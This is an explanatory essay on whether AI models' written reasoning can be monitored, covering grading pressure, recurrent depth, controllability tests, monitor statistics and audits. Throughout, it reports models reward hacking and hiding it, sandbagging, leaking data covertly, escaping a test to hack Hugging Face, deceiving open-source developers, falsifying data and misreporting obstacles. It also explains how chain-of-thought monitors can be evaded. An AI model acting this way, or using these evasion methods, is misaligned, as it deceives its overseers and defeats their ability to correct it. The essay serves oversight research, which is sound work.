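Training encourages cheating either way, because the grader gives cheating more points than honest failure. But when the grader reads the reasoning, training favours silent cheating five times as strongly as open cheating. A larger deduction could discourage open cheating, but it would favour silent cheating even more.

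Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the chain of thought. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in its text fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the view of the reasoning, hacking-related statements stayed roughly constant.

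Anyone who judged this model by searching its reasoning for those terms would have seen a big improvement while its behaviour got worse. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. The comparison run is good evidence that the pressure caused the change in the text. But one small run can't show how quickly the same thing would happen in a production model, and even at the end this model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks.

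### Grading by accident

Developers can apply this pressure without meaning to. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It discovered this when it built a system to detect such grading automatically and ran it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the outputs.

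OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done much damage, because it found no easily measured difference in the graders' scores when they could see the reasoning, and its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

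Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with this analysis. The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large effect on the graders but not a small one. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, so the comparison could not have detected a 1% effect. Small effects may also add up. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, and 1% of 1.5% of that is 1.5 billion, plausibly more training than in almost any experiment on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability.

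The monitorability score might also miss the loss of a rare kind of statement. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the graded outputs, and the grader marks it down only in those. Out of a million outputs, the grader would read 15,000, and 15 would contain such a statement. (The review gives a proportion ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) Training could remove these statements without changing the rest of the text. The reviewer gives about a 3% chance that the grading suppressed something like this. Even then, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to cause harm, but researchers would have lost an early sign of what the model was inclined to do.

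OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on chains of thought. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model, and the properties the researchers examined did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the text sounds, but warns that rare statements may respond to pressure at a different speed. It adds that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting it to reassure people.

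Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. The 8% figure measures how often the reasoning was visible to a grader, but the pressure on the text also depends on how much the reasoning changed the grader's scores. Both figures are needed to judge that pressure, and developers more often publish the first.

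Training can change a model's written reasoning even if the developer never grades it. The same layers produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model trained not to say something in its answers may also stop writing it in its reasoning, a spillover researchers have observed. OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the output of earlier ones, and the new models can learn to leave out whatever the earlier ones had learned to leave out. Redwood Research thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

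Reasoning is also getting harder to separate from output. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company has tried not to supervise the reasoning so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. But today's models mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those. What a company means when it says it does not train on the chain of thought therefore depends on which text it counts as chain of thought.

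### More layers between one token and the next

With recurrent depth, activations go back from a later layer to an earlier one and pass through the layers in between again before the model writes a token. If there are $a$ layers before the loop, $b$ layers inside it and $c$ after it, and the activations go through the loop $r$ times, then

$$\text{layers in sequence} = a + rb + c$$

A model with 10 layers before the loop, 80 inside it and 10 after it runs 100 layers in sequence if it goes through the loop once, 180 if it goes through twice, and 340 if it goes through four times. In each case it has to store the weights of only 100 layers, which makes the technique commercially attractive. According to Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers that loops twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory and costing less to run.

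Each extra loop lets the model carry out more dependent steps without writing anything. In He and colleagues' experiments, small models with more layers could follow much longer lists of rearrangements in one pass. So a model that loops might be able to leave out many more rows of the cup table than one that doesn't, although reusing the same weights may help less than adding new layers.

News that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth alarmed many safety researchers in September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) collects their reactions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was most worried that OpenAI would scale up the technique until models did nearly all their reasoning in activations. He had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July, and that investigation relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

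Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This relieved some of the critics, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had said the report was very bad if true. He called the clarification great news because it implied only a minor increase in unseen sequential work. On this account, Astra's loop does no more than extra layers would have done, and developers have been adding those for years.

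The reply answers the fear that Astra does most of its thinking before it writes anything, but leaves other questions open. A limit on depth doesn't show how much a model can do within that limit, and Astra is far better than earlier OpenAI models at answering without written steps. Outsiders can't check the figure, because OpenAI has not published the depth of GPT-4 or Astra. Pachocki was also writing about present models, and OpenAI and its competitors will be tempted to loop further if doing so makes a model better or cheaper.

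In fully latent reasoning, a model could do without written steps. A research design called Coconut ("chain of continuous thought") feeds the last layer's activations back in as the next input, where a conventional model would use a token. The model can repeat this as often as its designers allow. Its intermediate results don't correspond to particular words, so these steps leave no text for a reader to examine. Astra, by contrast, still writes tokens between passes and needs a written chain of thought on hard problems.

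### How far a model can change its text when told to

*CoT controllability* is a model's ability to change the form or content of its reasoning on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, for example to use only lowercase letters or to add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

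The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Many wrote in their chain of thought that they were failing to follow the instruction, but kept failing. OpenAI took this as good news, because a model that can't keep capital letters out of its reasoning while it works on a problem may also be unable to keep out an incriminating plan.

In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, and all of them had less control when they reasoned for longer. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. A small OLMo model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics, which suggests that this kind of training reduces control. But the training may have made the model worse at following instructions in general, so the result may not apply to commercial models, which are also trained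 to follow instructions.

Not every model had low control over its chain of thought. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists the 13 models as coming from OpenAI, Anthropic, Qwen and DeepSeek, with none from Google. In October 2026, Cheng reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

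GPT-6 Astra's results are very different from those of earlier OpenAI models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives these figures from the model's system card, OpenAI's safety report on it, for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long.

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

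Models have less control over longer chains of thought, and Astra tends to write shorter ones than Sol, so a comparison across all lengths would have favoured Astra. Comparing chains of similar length removes that advantage but probably introduces a smaller bias against Astra, since a problem that takes Astra 1,000 tokens is likely to be harder than one that takes Sol 1,000.

Tomek Korbak, who co-authored the March study and was still at OpenAI when Astra came out, reported that Astra's control had risen during reinforcement learning, unlike that of previous models, and that control was strongly correlated with no-CoT capability across several generations. He attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct pressure on the text or changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that capability explains all of the decline, because it was larger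 than earlier trends suggested and, as far as its author can tell, nobody had predicted it. It adds that this explanation would be the worst one for monitoring, because developers can correct a mistake in training but are unlikely to give up capability.

### Four causes that OpenAI studied

OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, on 10 November 2026. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. They treat both as proxies for monitorability, which is harder to measure.

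Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The result is called the base model. Researchers measure how well it predicts by its perplexity. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came at position $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

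A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity means better prediction. The study found that base models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. A model has to predict each token in a single pass, and the text it learns from often skips the steps behind a conclusion, so a model that gets better at predicting such text probably gets better at working out the missing steps without writing them down.

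The table gives the direction of each effect, along with what a reader might want to know about a particular model as a result.

| Cause | Effect | What to find out about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Better reasoning without a chain of thought | How well it does your kind of task when it has to answer at once |
| Some changes in architecture | Better reasoning without a chain of thought | Whether activations loop through its layers, and how many times |
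| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought | Whether its control rose during training, and whether graders saw its reasoning |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase control over the chain of thought | Which earlier models wrote the data, and how their developer had trained them |

The finding about architecture complicates the September account by OpenAI's staff, which played down architecture's role in Astra's decline. Both can be right if architecture matters in general but Astra's modest loop contributed little. Settling this would require knowing the size of each effect in Astra, because the direction alone doesn't show which cause mattered most.

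The finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March result, in which the OLMo model lost control as it trained. Both can be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Readers can therefore infer little about a model's control from a developer's statement that it used reinforcement learning, and they need a measurement on the finished model.

Pachocki and colleagues call the two measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. Controllability is an imperfect proxy partly because it measures an ability that a model may not use. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitoring in some of the tests. The March study had also pointed out that a model may control some features of its text better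 than others. A score based on lowercase letters and added words could therefore overstate or understate a model's ability to leave out a plan.

Similarly, high no-CoT capability means a model has less need to write out its steps, but doesn't show that it left them out. In Dhoot's tests, most models wrote out their steps even when given clues they could have used silently.

Developers could keep more of the reasoning in writing by using smaller models with longer chains of thought. Earlier OpenAI research found that such a model can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short chain of thought, and that it is easier to monitor. But it needs more computation for each request, which would be expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

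### Training for more informative text

Some researchers have tried to train models to write more informative chains of thought. The obvious method is to reward a model when a monitor can tell from its reasoning what it did, but the model may then learn to satisfy that particular monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a reward that needs no monitor and no labelled examples. It is based on the *mutual information* between the chain of thought and the model's own output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a question $q$, a chain of thought $C$ and an output $Y$, this is

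$$I(C;Y \mid q) = H(Y \mid q) - H(Y \mid C, q)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty, measured in bits. If a model answers yes to a question half the time and no the other half, a reader who sees only the question faces 1 bit of uncertainty. If the chain of thought always makes one of the two answers 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text supplied 0.53 bits.

The researchers tested this on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to obscure it from a monitor, and the third had been trained further on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models that had not become less monitorable, the training made it easier for monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses and made the written reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

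These results suggest that a loss of monitorability is at least partly reversible. But text can predict an output without revealing its cause. The argument about fish and cancer in Anthropic's experiment, for example, predicts the model's answer perfectly and never mentions the planted clue. The reward should therefore help readers more with predicting what the model is about to do than with understanding why. The reward also still applies to the text, and the easiest way to make a text predict an answer is to state the answer in it, so a developer would need to check that the model had done more than that.

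Counterfactual simulation training, which Hase and Potts proposed in 2026, comes closer to rewarding a model for stating what caused its answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought and predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. The first model gets a reward if the prediction is right. A simulator that read the argument about fish would wrongly predict the same answer with the clue removed, so the first model would get no reward. A chain that mentioned the clue would help the simulator predict correctly. The reward covers only the changes that researchers think to test, so a model might learn to mention the influences they test while omitting others.

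### Who can check a developer's account

Only the developer knows most of what a reader needs to know about training. System cards now often include controllability scores, and outsiders know about the accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies reported it. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models, as Zvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

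One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes made during training. They will assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but may not ask for a removal simply because the finding is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how that limits what readers can verify.

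## What the text can show about a model's intentions

Someone investigating an agent that broke into another company's servers will want to know whether it meant to. An *intention* here is a plan or goal that guides what the model does next. This definition doesn't require the model to be conscious. An investigator can check for an intention by comparing what the model wrote with what it did afterwards.

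### Considering, recalling, planning and doing

Suppose an agent is told to fix a program so that it passes a test, and not to change the test. Its chain of thought might contain any of these invented passages.

| What the text contains | Example | How a reader may misread it |
|---|---|---|
| A possibility considered | "I could just edit the expected value in the test." | As a decision to cheat |
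| A rule recalled | "The instructions say not to touch the tests." | As a decision to obey |
| A plan stated | "I'll set the expected value to 12 and run it again." | As proof that the agent did so |
| A plan carried out | "Cleaned up the test file, everything passes." (The log shows the edit.) | As harmless, because the agent describes it that way |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that checked GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly. The monitor flagged some runs as cheating when Sol had not cheated, partly because Sol had tried a hack and then undone it.

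GPT-6 Astra's wording caused the opposite problem, because the model often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. Comparing the edit with the instructions will probably reveal such a case, which a reader who searches only for an admission may miss.

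A stated plan needs the same check, because the agent may change the plan or fail to carry it out. Even a claim about what the agent has already done can be false, as when Claude wrote that it had used a calculator it didn't have.

A model's plan is easier to establish than the motive behind it. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario, the sentences about the model's own survival hardly affected what it did, though a reader could have taken them for its reason.

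### Finding a plan and not finding one

A stated plan followed by matching actions is strong evidence of intention, especially if the plan is specific. Guan, Wang and colleagues give an example in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study OpenAI published in December 2025. They gave a model a cybersecurity question and told it that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. In one run, the model reasoned about picking a wrong answer on purpose and wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." A model trying its best would be unlikely to write that. Deliberately doing badly on a test is called *sandbagging*.

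In another run, the model gave a wrong answer without writing anything of the kind. Guan and colleagues could not tell whether it had sandbagged silently or just got the question wrong.

The absence of a plan from the chain of thought is good evidence that the model had no plan if a model with one would nearly always have written it down. The less often it would have, the weaker the evidence. When the act takes a single command, for example, the model may have had nothing to work out in writing, so the absence of a written plan shows very little.

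OpenAI produced such silences in an experiment with a honeypot, a decoy server that an agent is not supposed to attack. Astra rarely attacked it unprompted, so the researchers told it to. A monitor that read only the chain of thought detected every successful attack. The researchers then added a message saying that such a monitor was in use, without asking Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor detected substantially fewer attacks. At the highest reasoning settings, some successful attacks consisted only of commands, with no chain of thought.

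The researchers gave Astra the goal in these runs, so the results show that it can carry out such a plan without writing about it, but not that it forms such plans by itself. A monitor that also saw the commands detected every attack.

### Why difficult plans should leave a trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations, gives a reason to expect that the most dangerous plans would appear in a model's written reasoning. The paper notes that severe harms usually take planning. To copy its own weights out of a company unnoticed, a model would have to work out many steps that depend on each other and keep the intermediate results somewhere. If the series of steps is long enough, those results have to pass through written tokens, as in the five-cups problem. Models tend to use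 words in their ordinary sense, so a person should be able to read at least part of a difficult plan.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud, when a model could not do the reasoning silently, from the *propensity* to do so, when it could but habitually writes the reasoning out anyway. Both can help a monitor, but the habit is less reliable because later training may remove it, or the model may override it when it detects that someone is reading. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far came from necessity and how much from habit.

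They also state several limits to the argument. If it holds, some of the reasoning appears in the text, but the incriminating part may not. Some dangerous acts may need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. As models get better at reasoning in their activations, the argument will cover fewer tasks. A more advanced model might also deliberately obscure the reasoning it still has to write out. The researchers warn that a benign-looking chain of thought can create a false sense of safety.

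The first of these limits seems the most serious. An agent planning to copy a large file out of a company might have to write down how much disk space is free, which connections are open and when the backup runs. None of these notes would look out of place in ordinary maintenance work.

OpenAI tested part of the argument by asking Astra to secretly solve a difficult mathematics problem while it worked on a programming task, and to hide the numerical answer in its code. Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve such problems, so it could not have solved them immediately. It did solve some, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. OpenAI concludes that its monitors would probably detect any harmful reasoning by Astra that is complex enough to need a chain of thought.

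The result supports the claim that necessary reasoning appears in the text in readable form. The wider conclusion is less certain, because mathematics stands out in a programming task and the monitor had instructions to look for it. Sabotage can use the same reasoning as the legitimate work. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra followed step-by-step instructions to send a model's requests to an unmonitored server. Astra described the change as a permitted test, and a monitor with access to everything except those instructions did not rate it suspicious enough to flag.

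### Scoring what an observer can predict

To measure monitorability, Guan and colleagues score a monitor's predictions against the right answers, which they get in three ways.

*Intervention evaluations* extend the hint test to other changes in the prompt, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. In *process evaluations*, the model solves a problem that has only a few possible solution paths, such as a problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor looks for evidence of one of those paths. *Outcome-property evaluations* test whether the monitor finds evidence of behaviour that the researchers can label from its results. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the tests pass, the model must have cheated.

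They score the monitor by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. The monitor's score is TPR × TNR. A monitor that guesses by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because its TNR is 0. Neither rate depends on how common the property is, so researchers can fairly compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does.

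OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought were substantially more effective than those that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors that saw only actions got middling scores, and those that saw everything generally did best. Longer chains were also easier to monitor. The advantage of reading the chain of thought makes sense for questions of intention, since a model can give the same wrong answer deliberately or by mistake.

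An important exception was Scruples, a task designed to test whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear. Monitorability was very low on this task, and METR had also expected chains of thought not to reveal this behavior.

The researchers asked the model afterwards whether it had, for instance, done "something sketchy", while its earlier reasoning was still available to it. Giving the monitor the new chain of thought along with the earlier one improved its predictions. Adding only the model's answer helped less. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

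A test can easily find a hidden intention where there is none, as a later correction to one study shows. In the original study, monitorability on a sandbagging task seemed to fall late in a training run. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the fall to chance. They had sampled each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and had kept every question on which the unwanted behaviour was more common with it. Even if an intervention does nothing, random variation will produce such a difference on about half the questions. Late in training, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was losing points for failing to detect sandbagging that wasn't happening.

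The researchers now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. Late in training, too few questions qualified under this method for the researchers to report a score.

### How GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compare

OpenAI ran an updated version of the suite on GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than Sol's for most lengths, and a monitor with access to everything also did worse overall on Astra than on Sol.

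Most of the gap came from shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed among longer chains but remained on two tests, one about destructive actions and one about patients' opinions in health questions. The intervention changed Astra's answers on these tests, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. A reader could not have inferred the intervention's influence from such reasoning, however long it was.

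Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but better detection is not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions. OpenAI notes that Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding the leak, not because it intended to hide it any less.

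OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. In the summary that Zvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting that it was being tested, and that it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Both new models were also more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. An investigator can check for this by looking in the chain of thought for obstacles that the final report leaves out.

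Zvi concludes that OpenAI should expect that chain-of-thought monitoring already has little value in the cases that matter, or soon will. He also accepts that monitors can still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts when they can also see the model's actions. An evasion test measures how well a model hides things when researchers push it to. If a model does better at hiding things on this test, a chain of thought with no sign of bad intentions is less reassuring, but the result doesn't show that the model's ordinary reasoning has become less informative.

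### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

*OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack, METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

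A record of the break-in could hardly have settled that question, because either motive might lead an agent to the same servers and files. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's inquiry, as writing that the work would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought.

Reasoning written before an action can help show whether an agent wanted to understand a scoring program or copy the answers, if it states what the agent hopes to find and the agent's next actions fit. Suppose an agent writes that it wants to know why a correct solution scored zero, then opens the scoring program and leaves the answer file alone. That would be good evidence that it wanted to understand the program. If it went on to copy the answers, the same sentence would be much weaker evidence.

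METR judged what *mainly* seemed to drive the attack, so there may have been other motives. The two goals also overlap, since an agent that knows how a scorer works can use that knowledge to score well without doing the task. The attempt to cover their tracks shows that agents planned to avoid notice, but either motive could explain it. When many agents work together, one may also adopt a plan because another suggested it. Its chain of thought would then show the plan, and an investigator would have to look for the motive in what the other agent wrote.

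Thinking about a scorer is not misconduct in itself. OpenAI uses a monitor to judge whether a model's reasoning about a scorer, or about being watched, led to the model's behaviour in tests. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement is "necessarily not causal", because the monitor only interprets the text.

### A rule noted and then broken

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a clear case of a model recalling a rule and then breaking it. OpenAI reports that AISI gave the model, Astra, difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, and other models played the outside world. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise. It invented identities, made useful contributions to win the developers' trust, and then tried to get malicious code accepted.

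AISI examined a subset of runs that were more likely to lead to such attacks. In all of them, Astra's chain of thought included reasoning about the scope of the task, but Astra often then exceeded that scope. A reader who saw only that reasoning might have taken it as a sign of good conduct.

It is harder to say whether Astra *decided* to break the rule. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, it attacked in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled the internet out more explicitly, it attacked in 2 of 500. A model that ignored limits would not have responded so strongly to a clearer one, so in many of the 60 runs Astra may have read the unclear wording in its own favour. According to Financial Express, AISI later reported completed attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. These rates evidently depend a lot on the set-up, and none of them is an estimate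 of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use.

Other evidence counts against an innocent misunderstanding. Astra asked the user for permission to take certain actions 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it had recognised in its chain of thought that the messages were automated, so it had reason to know that nobody had agreed. The false identities are even stronger evidence of a plan to deceive the developers, because they required several coordinated steps that make little sense without such a plan.

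Astra also often considered that the whole environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nothing is real, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do on real systems. AISI did not know how far this affected Astra's actions and was running further experiments. AISI also noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before exceeding their limits. A sentence such as "this is only a test" may therefore show what the model assumed, but the action can still be unsafe.

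AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning. Investigators who rely on summaries may have much less evidence, because up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated hacking runs when AISI used the ordinary API.

### What a flag and an all-clear are worth

People will never investigate most chains of thought, so automated monitors have to flag the ones that deserve attention. The detector in METR's experiment with clues caught 99.3% of the runs it was meant to catch and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others, which would give it a g-mean² score of about 0.96. Suppose a detector with these rates checks a million runs for harmful plans, and one run in 1,000 contains such a plan.

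| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful plan | 993 | 7 | 1,000 |
| No harmful plan | 37,962 | 961,038 | 999,000 |
| Total | 38,955 | 961,045 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 38,955 flagged runs, 993 (about 2.5%) contain a harmful plan, so a flag is only a reason to look closer. The absence of a flag seems much more reliable, with about seven harmful plans per million unflagged runs.

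OpenAI had Astra and Sol redo the last step of 54,218 tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The flags are not confirmed cases, but a rate on the order of one in 1,000 is plausible. The monitor has a higher category for acts that form part of a broader harmful plan, which OpenAI has seen assigned only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor.

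A detector that wrongly flagged 3.8% of the 54,218 runs would have raised about 2,000 false alarms per model, so OpenAI's monitor must use much stricter criteria for flagging a run. Stricter criteria usually make a monitor miss more of the runs it should flag.

The figure of seven in a million holds only if the detector still catches 99.3% of harmful plans outside the test. The next table shows the figure for lower detection rates, with everything else unchanged.

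| Share of harmful plans caught | Harmful plans per million unflagged runs |
|---|---|
| 99.3% | 7 |
| 50% | 520 |
| 11% | 925 |
| 0% | 1,039 |

Without any detector, the figure would be 1,000. At 11%, the absence of a flag is therefore almost no evidence that a run contains no harmful plan. At 0%, an unflagged run is slightly more likely than average to contain a harmful plan, because none of the flagged runs contain one.

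The last two rows are close to what OpenAI measured when it told Astra to sandbag and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and none on a set of programming tasks. It caught nearly all of Sol's on the same set of questions. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was monitored but didn't tell it to avoid detection, the monitor did about as well on the dangerous-knowledge questions as it did without the warning, so the drop came from the instruction to avoid detection.

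The figures for METR's detector come from very different conditions, in which 2025 models were instructed to use the clues. Nobody can measure the same rate for models that secretly pursue their own plan, because that would require knowing in which runs they did so.

The misses are also unlikely to be random. If a plan escapes one monitor because the model wrote nothing about it, a second monitor reading the same text will miss it too. Two monitors that each miss 0.7% of harmful plans would therefore probably both miss more than the roughly one in 20,000 expected if their misses were independent. A second monitor that checks the model's actions or activations helps more because it uses different evidence.

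A model may behave differently outside a test, even a well-designed one. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought expressed awareness of being evaluated in about half of the samples. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.
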